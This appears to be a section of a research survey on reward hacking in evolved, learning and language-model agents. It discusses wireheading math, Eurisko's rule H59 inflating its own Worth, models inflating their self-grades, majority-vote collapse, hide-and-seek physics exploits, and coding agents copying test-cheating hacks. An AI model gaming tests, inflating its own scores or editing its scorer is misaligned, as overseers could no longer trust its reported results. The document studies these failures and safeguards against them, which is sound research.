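Suppose an agent has set its reward to a constant $c$. If its life never ends, every course of action brings the same discounted total, $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Many learning algorithms strengthen an action in proportion to its advantage, meaning how much more reward it brought than expected. Once the agent expects the constant, the advantage is always zero and learning stops. In Q-learning, the estimated values of all actions approach $c/(1-\gamma)$. If the estimates start at zero and $c$ is positive, the agent at first tends to repeat whatever it happened to try, because only that action's estimate has risen. A constant reward doesn't help the agent learn to find food, so it may starve.

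The calculation changes if death ends the stream of reward. An agent that lives for $n$ more steps then collects

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a life of 10 steps is worth 9.6, one of 100 steps 63.4, one of 500 steps 99.3, and an endless one 100. A positive constant therefore rewards staying alive, as in Everitt and colleagues' survival agent. A negative constant rewards dying quickly, and zero gives no preference. With a positive constant, the incentive to survive is weak when death is far off. An agent with enough energy for 500 steps gains at most 0.7 by securing more, while one with enough for only 10 steps can gain about 90.

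Not every agent could learn this. If its reward were constant, an agent that learns only from its own life, like Kanagawa and Doya's, would receive the same reward at every step until it died and could no longer learn, so it would need to foresee its death. In a population that shares one policy, like Bailey's Ents, agents could learn from the deaths of others.

None of the simulated populations in the earlier sections tested selection against wireheaders, but a small model gives an idea of what to expect. In each generation, let a fraction $\mu$ of the offspring of ordinary agents become wireheaders, and let the offspring of wireheaders inherit the habit. Wireheaders leave fewer offspring by a fraction $s$. If $p$ is their share of the population, the share of ordinary agents changes each generation by the factor

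$$\frac{1-\mu}{1-sp}$$

The population is stable when this factor is 1, which means $p = \mu/s$. If $\mu$ is 1% and wireheaders all starve before they reproduce, they make up 1% of each generation. Their share is 2% if they lose half their offspring, and 50% if they lose one in fifty offspring. In Kanagawa and Doya's richest worlds, agents survived whatever their reward function, so selection would have removed few wireheaders there. A survival agent could spread if guarding its reward made it live longer and have more offspring.

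The model assumes that wireheading is inherited. If every agent instead had a 30% chance of discovering how to control its reward, whatever its parents did, then 30% of each generation would wirehead, however many of them starved. Selection could reduce that figure only through inherited traits that make the discovery less likely. These could include a reward function that steers agents away from the controls, but also a weaker ability to learn. Selection also doesn't act against wireheading that starts after an agent has had all its offspring.

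Above all, agents must not be able to change their own fitness. An agent that sets its reward to the maximum still runs out of energy if it cannot edit the simulation's record of its energy. But if fitness is a stored score that agents can change, a wireheader can raise its fitness too, and selection will then spread wireheading.

### Eurisko's self-promoting rule

This happened in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat began in 1976. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program searched for new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields from war games to chip design. Each concept and heuristic had a number called Worth, which served as a fitness measure. George Johnson reports that Worth could rise to 1,000, and that in a game of space battles the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 once Eurisko found that armour protected ships against them.

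One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see why at first, but then found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were hard to build because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to a level that the rest of the system could not modify.

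Eurisko generated new rules, and its scoring favoured one, H59, that inflated its own Worth. This required no plan and no desire for a high score. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes such heuristics as parasites that captured the criterion used to score them. Lenat also reports accidents that resemble those of an ignorant agent. One heuristic proposed eliminating all machine-made heuristics, and was among the first that Eurisko eliminated. Whenever Eurisko modified the code that controlled its own operation, it introduced a bug.

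These are anecdotes from the program's builder, who does not say how often such things happened. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that Eurisko's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive heuristics by hand. Newer systems may have less of this protection. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging type of agent system that can also revise how it evaluates its own progress.

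### Language models that produce their own rewards

The best experimental evidence comes from language models trained on rewards that they produce themselves. Africa and Ting tested the most direct version of this. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B classify film reviews as positive or negative, solve single-digit arithmetic problems and write one-sentence summaries of news articles. After each answer, the model gave itself a grade between 0 and 1. This grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the model still graded itself but the reward came from an external score.

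When Llama's own grades determined its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality score stayed near 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, both were about 0.20. Llama's average grade for summaries exceeded the quality score by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it had no effect on the reward. Overconfidence may therefore explain more than half of the inflation. The gap was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can wirehead and keep doing its task.

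A less direct method rewards agreement among a model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, answer each problem 32 times. Answers that matched the most common one received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. This works at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. Test accuracy roughly doubled with each of the three sets of training problems, and with two of them it matched the best accuracy from training with correct answers.

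The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on the correct answers kept improving. The self-produced reward jumped when accuracy collapsed, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving one answer to everything earns the maximum reward. The model could do this without access to the scoring code because it controlled all 32 votes.

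The constant-reward calculation explains why the collapse did not always happen. When all 32 answers agree, each receives a reward of 1, so their advantage is zero and learning stops. In a run on 30 problems, the model soon settled on one answer for each problem, and its accuracy stayed high. With thousands of problems, new disagreements keep arising, and giving the same answer to every problem is an easy way to remove them. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, training on majority votes pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

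Later studies found the same pattern more widely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that reward a model for agreement or for confidence. With every method, performance rose and then fell, and the timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 1,024 problems. Majority voting improved only the models specialised in mathematics, except for a temporary gain in Qwen2.5-3B, a general model that collapsed after 500 steps of training on science problems. Rewarding a model's own certainty led to collapse in every setting.

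*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It compares the training updates that majority votes and correct labels would produce from the same sets of answers, using five models. After correction for sampling noise, the similarity in direction was between 0.997 and 1.013, where 1 means identical and higher values come from estimation error. Wrong votes did little harm because each update combines many problems. If the errors on different problems are unrelated, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of problems, while the useful signal grows in proportion to the number of problems.

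If each label is flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its size, or 40% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same share of labels by a rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the update did not keep its direction. This is consistent with the collapses, since a model that gives one answer to every problem makes the same error everywhere. Training with correct labels still gave better results by the end of their experiments.

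Several changes delay or prevent collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also takes votes on rephrased versions of each question. Its voting accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models, while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on a labelled 1% of the DAPO problems. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse through three passes over them. When they took all the votes from the original model before training began, training remained stable and the model performed about as well as with continually updated votes. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, this method evaluates later behaviour by the initial standard, so the model cannot raise its reward by changing how it votes.

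## Do many agents keep reward hacking in check or spread it?

The language models in the last section hacked rewards that depended only on their own answers. In a simulated society, the outcome of a hack also depends on the other agents, who may fight back if it harms them or copy it if they see it. Even before any hacking, the other agents' behaviour affects which rewards lead to offspring.

### When the population moves the target

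Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reward and fitness can drift apart as agents evolve. Selection slowly brings an agent's reward function into line with fitness, but it also changes the other agents, and with them what fitness requires. For agent $i$, the environment is

$$E^i = p(s^i_{t+1} \mid s^i_t,\, a^i_t,\, \pi^{-i})$$

$E^i$ is the probability of each next state, given the present state, agent $i$'s action and $\pi^{-i}$, the policies of all the other agents. If only agent $i$ learns, $E^i$ stays fixed and there is a best reward function to find, as in the optimal reward framework. If all the agents learn, $E^i$ keeps changing and the evolving rewards have no clear point at which to settle.

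For example, a strong reward for cleaning is useful in Cleanup while the other players only pick apples. If all five players inherit it, they may all stay at the aquifer and leave the apples unpicked. They then collect a lot of reward but have little fitness. This is a hack in the inner loop, even though selection favoured the same reward function earlier. Selection may also be slow to correct it, because policies can change within a life while inherited rewards change only at birth.

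Abrantes and colleagues did not measure this drift, since they evolved no rewards. Instead they wrote a fixed reward that follows fitness by definition. At every step, a living agent receives

$$r_t^i = \sum_{j\ \text{alive}} k(g^i, g^j)$$

where $k$ is the fraction of genes that agents $i$ and $j$ have in common. An agent gets one point for itself, one for every living agent with identical genes, and part of a point for more distant relatives. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the relatives that will live on, with later steps discounted. The program has to know every agent's genes, so Abrantes and colleagues note that such a reward is possible only in a simulation.

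In the simpler world, five founders with different genes gathered food on a grid, produced identical offspring and could attack their neighbours. A killer took half of its victim's food. At first, agents attacked everyone they met. As they became better at finding food, families grew and violence within families peaked, then fell as agents learned to recognise and spare relatives. In the last phase, old agents that could no longer reproduce let the young eat them without fighting back. The population grew and the average lifespan fell.

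Cannibalism helped the family's genes spread, so it was not a hack of this reward. If a designer wanted agents to be gentle with the old, the fault would lie in the fitness measure. Even a reward that follows a changing target perfectly leaves the outer loop open to hacking.

### Competition searches for flaws

Competition gives agents a reason to look for any flaw in the simulation that their opponents have not yet used. The best-known demonstration is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders and as many seekers moved around a simulated arena with boxes and ramps they could push and lock in place. At each step, hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. The reward function stayed fixed throughout and gave agents nothing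 for touching the objects.

| Training episodes | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers climb in over ramps |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

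Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulation let them push themselves along even when they were off the ground. The hiders partly contained this exploit, without a designer's help, by locking the boxes. Their reward still kept falling, probably because teams of one or two did not have time to lock every box.

Seekers had no counter to hiders who left the arena behind a shield of boxes, so the designers had to discourage this with a rule that took 10 points from any agent that went too far outside. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

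Competition also makes exploits harder to notice in the scores. The exploits in the circle-packing search stood out because their scores were impossibly high. In hide-and-seek, one team gains exactly what the other loses, so the average score stays at zero however the agents play. Baker and colleagues therefore watched the agents play and tracked how far they moved the boxes and ramps.

### Cheating spreads through shared work

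Agents that see one another's work can also copy a hack. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

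Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could read a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Later experiments changed one thing at a time:

| Comparison | Cheated in the first case | Cheated in the second case |
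|---|---|---|
| No cheat in view: agents are told that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, or are not told | 44% | 6% |
| Cheat in view: still accepted, or reversed after an audit | 96% | 68% |
| New problem in the same conversation: after an accepted cheat, or after an empty record | 70% | 32% |
| New problem for a fresh agent with the first agent's notes: after an accepted cheat, or after an empty record | 39% | 32% |

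The first row shows that agents can start cheating without an example. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that they also learn a working method from the record. The method matters, because most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because, apart from the planted cheater, the agents' own earlier choices determined who had a cheating neighbour.

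Not every model copies. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in all of them.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained models to hack in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models on documents about the testing software, then on hard programming problems with a flawed test program that solutions could exploit. They then took code that two of the resulting hackers had written for other tasks and gave it as examples to 14 models that had not had this training. Code counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed test program and failed a strict one. The table shows how often some of the models hacked after ten examples.

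| Model that saw the examples | Examples from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Examples from Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |

A model with a low rate here can still hack under other conditions. With the Qwen examples, GPT-5.5 hacked in 24.9% of the cases where it failed at first and received error reports. Llama-3.3-70B hardly ever copied code, but it hacked on 40.9% of problems when the Qwen model wrote its plans in ordinary language and could revise them. It never hacked with a planner that had not learned to hack.

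Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare hack spreads. Let $x$ be the share of hacks among the submissions that pass the flawed tests, and let each new agent see $k$ of these. If $x$ is small, the chance that one of them is a hack is about $kx$. An agent that sees one hack produces a passing hack of its own with probability $\theta_1$, so about $kx\theta_1$ of all attempts become hacks. Without a hack in view, agents pass with probability $u_0$. The share of hacks in the next round is therefore about

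$$x' \approx \mathcal{R}\,x, \qquad \mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Hacks spread if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five submissions and, when one of them is a hack, copies it 10% of the time. On easy tasks with $u_0 = 0.8$, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.63, and the share of hacks falls from 1% to about 0.15% in four rounds. On hard tasks with $u_0 = 0.3$, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.67, and the share grows from 1% to about 7.7% over the same period. The formula assumes agents never hack without an example and their responses do not change over time.

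Chains of agents behaved roughly as the formula predicts. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks, but on hard tasks hacks often persisted after the original hacker had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one hack became more common along the chain, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

Vaid's high rates come from a setting where no honest program could pass the tests, so there were no honest successes to dilute the cheats. Honest failures even encouraged cheating. After seeing six honest teammates fail, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Cheating should spread much less in a simulated society where honest work usually succeeds.

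### Copying a hack and inheriting a hackable reward

The agents that copied hacks in these studies had fixed weights and were not learning from a reward function at the time. They picked up the hacks from text, and the effect mostly disappeared once that text was gone. In Vaid's experiments, a fresh agent given only its predecessor's notes cheated little more than usual, and none of 3,055 agents cheated after the networks moved on to a second problem.

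Unlike an agent that copies a hack, a newborn agent that inherits a hackable reward function has to discover the hack itself, and it may do so because its reward favours it. Preventing this would require changing the reward or the environment, because erasing every record of the hack would leave the incentive in place. Copying is faster and can spread a hack through a whole population within one lifetime, but a hackable reward can persist for any number of lifetimes. The language-model studies are evidence only about copying.

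Some systems mix the two. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that such agents pass acquired experience directly to their descendants, for example through a shared library of tools. Bailey's RULE could do something similar with rewards, because Ents that copied an unexpectedly rewarding hack would pass on a higher coefficient for the activity the hack exploits.

Selection can also favor agents that spread hacks. Hu and colleagues had a language model assign each task to one of four coders, based on their past work and test results. Several of the models in this role chose the hacking coder more often than an otherwise identical coder that had not learned to hack. When the hacker gets more tasks, the others see more hacked code. Similarly, in a program search, programs that contain an exploit can come to dominate those selected as parents.

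But hacks do not always build up over generations. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) follows a line of agents that inherited software rather than a reward function. The software was rewritten many times, and the surviving versions were selected by a grade. On 38 test cases of a kind that the grade did not cover, the original agent hacked in 55% (about 21 cases), a later one in 39% and a still later one in 32% (about 12). The researchers do not know which rewrites caused the fall.

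### Can agents police one another?

Agents can keep hacking in check only if some of them notice a hack, have a reason to act against it, and can stop it without giving up more than they are willing to.

Language models are better at noticing cheats than at the other parts of keeping them in check. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. However, the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated anyway. Hu and colleagues found that separate reviewers blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed tests. The strictest reviewers also rejected some correct solutions. Evolved agents may find cheating harder to detect, since a cheater can fake the signals of cooperation that others rely on.

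Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record showed one teammate's cheat without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. In the networks, 12% cheated after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. Warnings mostly failed after the automatic check had passed the hack, which is when they are most needed. Once the record marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

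Agents also need a reason to resist a hack. The hiders fought back against box riding because it lowered their reward, but some hacks benefit everyone. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to control ten agents in versions of Cleanup and Gathering, a game in which agents collect apples and can attack rivals. The models improved their programs over several rounds, and Gallego saw no sign of hacking in these experiments. He then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find hacks, and it wrote five programs that altered the simulation itself. All five passed the validity checks, and the most effective one multiplied the reward of the agent using it by 59.

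Some of these hacks also helped the other nine agents. One gave the group an efficiency (total reward per step) of 5.99, while the best ordinary setup in Cleanup averaged 2.75. It also scored better on sustainability, which measures how late in the game agents still find apples. The other agents have no reason to oppose such a hack, and a fitness measure that scores the whole society would select for it. Shared reward networks stop selfish agents from exploiting generous ones, but they don't prevent hacks that benefit the whole group.

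Even agents harmed by a hack may prefer to let someone else deal with it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which seven language-model agents receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. Agents can join a group that allows punishment, in which one agent can pay 1 token to take 3 away from another.

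Suppose all seven join and one contributes nothing. Each token in the pool returns only 1.6/7, or 0.23, to the agent that contributed it, so keeping all 20 saves the free-rider 15.4 tokens. A punisher has to spend 6 tokens to take away more than that. If the free-rider then contributes in full, every other member gains 4.6 tokens per round. The punisher recovers its 6 tokens in the second round, but the five bystanders gain the same amount per round without spending anything, so each agent does best if another one punishes.

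The results give little support to the idea that language models enforce cooperation by punishment. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, compared with 0.06 times for Llama and zero for GPT-4o. Llama's and GPT-4o's cooperation did not depend on the threat of punishment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens, and 69% of its choices counted as free-riding. All three models are now old.

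Policing also requires agents to respond to what others do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a similar game with Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. People gradually contribute less in such games, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose over ten rounds. Teo concludes that these small models do not revise their beliefs about the other players during the game. Such agents would be poor at judging whom to punish.

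Evolution could in principle produce a reward for punishing hackers, but none of these experiments tested that. If agents meet at random, such a reward would die out for the same reason as a reward for helping, unless punishers gain more from punishing than they lose. Punishment that takes little from the punisher, like the tags in Cleanup and Harvest, would make it easier for the reward to survive, but agents can also use such punishment against honest rivals.

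## What happens when language models write the reward functions?

Evolution in the simulated populations mostly adjusted a few numbers in a fixed reward formula. A language model can write the whole reward function as a program and choose its terms. Several research groups have built searches around this ability, mostly for simulated robots. Each search repeats the same loop:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the program code of the environment, which shows what a reward function could measure.
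2. It writes a batch of candidate reward functions.
3. A new agent trains in the simulation on each candidate.
4. A separate task score, such as how often the robot succeeds, rates each trained agent.
5. The model receives the scores and training records of the best candidates and writes new ones based on them.

This is the optimal reward framework again, with the task score as the fitness measure and a language model in place of random mutation. Training takes up most of the time. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) estimate that for robot control tasks, a single evaluation takes hours and a full search takes hundreds of hours. These searches therefore try dozens or hundreds of reward functions, while Singh and colleagues tried tens of thousands in their small grids.

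### Eureka and REvolve

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known. It used GPT-4 to write reward functions for 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. For each task, it ran five searches of five rounds, with 16 candidates per round, or 400 reward functions in total. Only the best candidate from each round went into the next prompt, along with a record of how each term of that reward function had changed during training, because a score alone does not show which term went wrong. Without this record, results on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

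Eureka's reward functions matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' own researchers on 24 of the 29 tasks. The learning algorithm used settings that suited the human-written rewards, so the comparison did not favour Eureka. Most of Eureka's reward functions correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that correlated negatively did much better than the human ones. These tests all ran in simulation, though a successor called DrEureka put a trained policy on a physical robot.

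Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a task score may not match what people want. In one test, a person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and wrote comments, and GPT-4 received these comments in place of the automatic feedback. The resulting humanoid ran slightly slower than the one from the original search, but its gait was safer and more stable. A large majority of 20 users preferred it.

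In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) object that Eureka's method is circular, because anyone who can write a good fitness measure could probably write a good reward function too. For some tasks, though, the fitness measure is easier to write. It is easy to check whether a robot hand has opened a door, but an agent rewarded only for opening the door may never learn how. The objection is more convincing for tasks such as driving, where people recognise good behaviour but struggle to define it.

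REvolve therefore uses human judgements as the fitness measure. In each generation, ten people each watched 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and chose the better behaviour in each pair. The Elo system, which ranks chess players, turned these choices into fitness scores. The evaluators also ticked boxes to show what was good and what needed work, and GPT-4 received this feedback. To make a new reward function, GPT-4 either changed one term of an existing reward function or combined terms from two. REvolve split the population of reward functions into groups and kept a new one if its score was at least its group's average.

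New evaluators then compared the best policies. In the driving simulation, a human driver scored 1,586, REvolve 1,575, a version of REvolve with an automatic score 1,529, and Eureka with human feedback 1,499. On the usual Elo scale, REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka means people would prefer its driving about 61% of the time. Hazra and colleagues could run only two random seeds because one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors.

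Human judges can miss dangerous behaviour too. If a car did something dangerous once every half hour, it would appear in only about 2% of 40-second clips. A search that relies on such clips can favour reward functions whose agents only look safe, which would be reward hacking with human judgements as the fitness measure.

### Who gets the reward in a team?

With several agents, a reward function also has to divide the credit for what they achieve together. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two simulated chefs make soup. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the chefs, and one, the supplier, has to pass ingredients and dishes across it to the other, the cook.

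Only the delivery of a soup with three onions counts towards the task score, and it is worth 20 points. Agents that received no other reward never delivered one. Overcooked therefore comes with shaping, meaning extra rewards for steps on the way: 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for a useful dish pickup and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. In Urgun and Gungor's experiments, agent $i$ learns from

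$$r_i^{\text{train}} = \frac{r^{\text{task}}}{n} + r_i^{\text{shape}}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. The built-in shaping goes only to the chef who performs the action. It also has a flaw, because the chefs can start cooking an incomplete soup and still get 5 for picking it up. Agents trained with it delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. None was valid, and 386 contained a single onion.

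Urgun and Gungor then had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, search for better reward functions under three conditions. In the first, modelled on Eureka, it wrote each candidate in response to a single prompt. In the second, it worked as an agent that could inspect files, analyse records and run short trials. In the third, the same agent also had a diagnostic tool that measures what a reward function encourages. For Overcooked, the tool replays a recorded moment twice, once with a chef acting and once with the chef standing still, and compares the rewards:

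$$d_i = r_i^{\text{train}}(\text{act}) - r_i^{\text{train}}(\text{stay})$$

With the built-in shaping, $d_i$ is +5 for picking up a worthless soup. It should be negative.

Each search could use as much training as six full runs of 409,600 steps. The Eureka-style search used this to train six candidates. The agents trained four candidates in full and could also run up to eight quarter-length trials. The task score determined which reward function won. Urgun and Gungor then froze the winner and used it to train new agents on five new random seeds, so that a lucky run during the search could not inflate the final result.

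| Reward used in training | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Written by hand | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Agent without diagnostics | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Agent with diagnostics | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

All the figures are average task scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, the chefs have separate kitchens but share two pots. In the foraging game, two agents must collect each item of food together, and the highest possible score is 1. The hand-written reward for both Overcooked layouts is the built-in shaping reward, split equally between the chefs.

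The search with diagnostics shows that removing an exploit is not enough. When the model penalised invalid soups in Forced Coordination, the agents stopped making them but delivered nothing. The score rose to 110.7 in a single development run after the model added a reward, shared by both chefs, for placing ingredients. It reached 128.7 when the supplier also received credit for each valid soup the cook picked up.

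Urgun and Gungor directly tested the effect of sharing the reward by changing who received it but not the total. Under the winning reward function, the cook got 4.5 and the supplier 1.5 when the cook put a useful ingredient in the pot. When all 6 went to the cook, the average score fell from about 68 to 0.4, because the supplier largely stopped passing ingredients. The supplier is in the same position as an agent that cleans the aquifer in Cleanup. This result applies only when each agent learns from its own reward, because the split makes no difference to agents that all learn from the team's total.

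The evidence that diagnostics lead to better reward functions is weaker. The winning reward function scored 128.7 in the development run that selected it, 87.2 on the five fresh seeds and about 68 on the five other seeds used for the sharing test. Scores typically fall like this when a search picks its winner partly by luck. In Forced Coordination, the 95% confidence interval for the winner's lead over the hand-written reward runs from −8.8 to 50.3, so the true lead could be zero. The winner's lead over the Eureka-style search shrank from 22.1 points to 4.9 when training lasted twice as long. Urgun and Gungor also ran each search only once.

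### What does the task score catch?

The main safeguard in these systems is to train agents on the written reward but use the original task score to select reward functions and report results. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a reward function then can't be selected simply because it gives larger rewards. With Overcooked's built-in shaping, a cook gets at least 8 points for a soup with one onion: 3 for the onion and 5 for picking up the soup. That soup adds nothing to the task score, so a search based on that score can reject the reward function that encouraged it.

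The safeguard works only if the system being scored has no access to the scorer. In Li and colleagues' system, a language-model agent runs the search. It reads the full history of results, keeps notes and decides what to try next. The scoring program runs outside the agent's workspace, none of the agent's tools can start it, and the agent can't change past scores. Eurisko had no such barrier, and its rule H59 raised its own Worth.

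But selecting on the task score does not help when that score is a poor measure of the designer's aim. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) evolved reward functions for a robot crossing a space with up to 20 simulated people. To save computing time, it first checked whether each candidate ranked recorded journeys in the same order as a set of simple rules, which rank by success first, then progress, then collisions. Only later stages trained policies, first small ones and then full ones. The table compares the result with CrowdNav++, an existing navigation system with a hand-written reward.

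| Measure | CrowdNav++ | EvoNav |
|---|---|---|
| Journeys that reach the goal | 89.35% | 93.22% |
| Journeys that end in a collision | 7.88% | 4.47% |
| Time spent in people's predicted paths | 4.18% | 7.71% |

With the evolved reward function, the robot reached its goal more often and hit fewer people, but it got in their way almost twice as much. When the simulated people behaved more predictably, this intrusion rose from 3.06% to 8.89%. Reward functions from Eureka and another language-model method caused similar increases. Zhao and colleagues treat intrusion as a secondary measure, but it is the main one for a designer who wants a considerate robot.

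The hand-made driving score in the REvolve experiments has a similar weakness. In a test with heavier traffic, REvolve's policy scored 0.68, close to a human driver's 0.75, even though the policy lasted an average of 135 steps and the human completed all 1,000.

More searching improves whatever the score measures. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in three roles, which invent new reward terms, make cautious corrections and combine existing reward functions. The system keeps the five best reward functions found so far. In a task with a pen and two robot hands, success rose from 39% after 16 candidates to 90% after 80 and 92% after 112. After the first round, every role receives the top-ranked reward function in its prompt, so an exploit could spread as it can in program searches.

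### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Another safeguard limits the form of the reward function instead of testing its results. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, give the hypothetical example of warehouse robots that earn points by picking up and dropping the same screw. Suppose each pickup brings a bonus of 1, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and a robot picks up the screw at every second step. Its total is

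$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 50$$

Potential-based shaping makes this loop worthless. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for states closer to the goal. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

This is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the potential is 1 when the robot holds the screw and 0 when it does not. Picking up the screw then adds 0.99 to the reward. Dropping it on the next step adds −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later. The two amounts cancel, however many times the robot picks up and drops the screw.

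The same happens on any path. The extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The first bracket adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it, the second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and the third subtracts it, and so on. After $T$ steps, only two terms remain:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

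If the task continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer can set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the shaping adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ in total, which depends only on where the agent started. This changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the original and shaped reward functions are equivalent and therefore unhackable.

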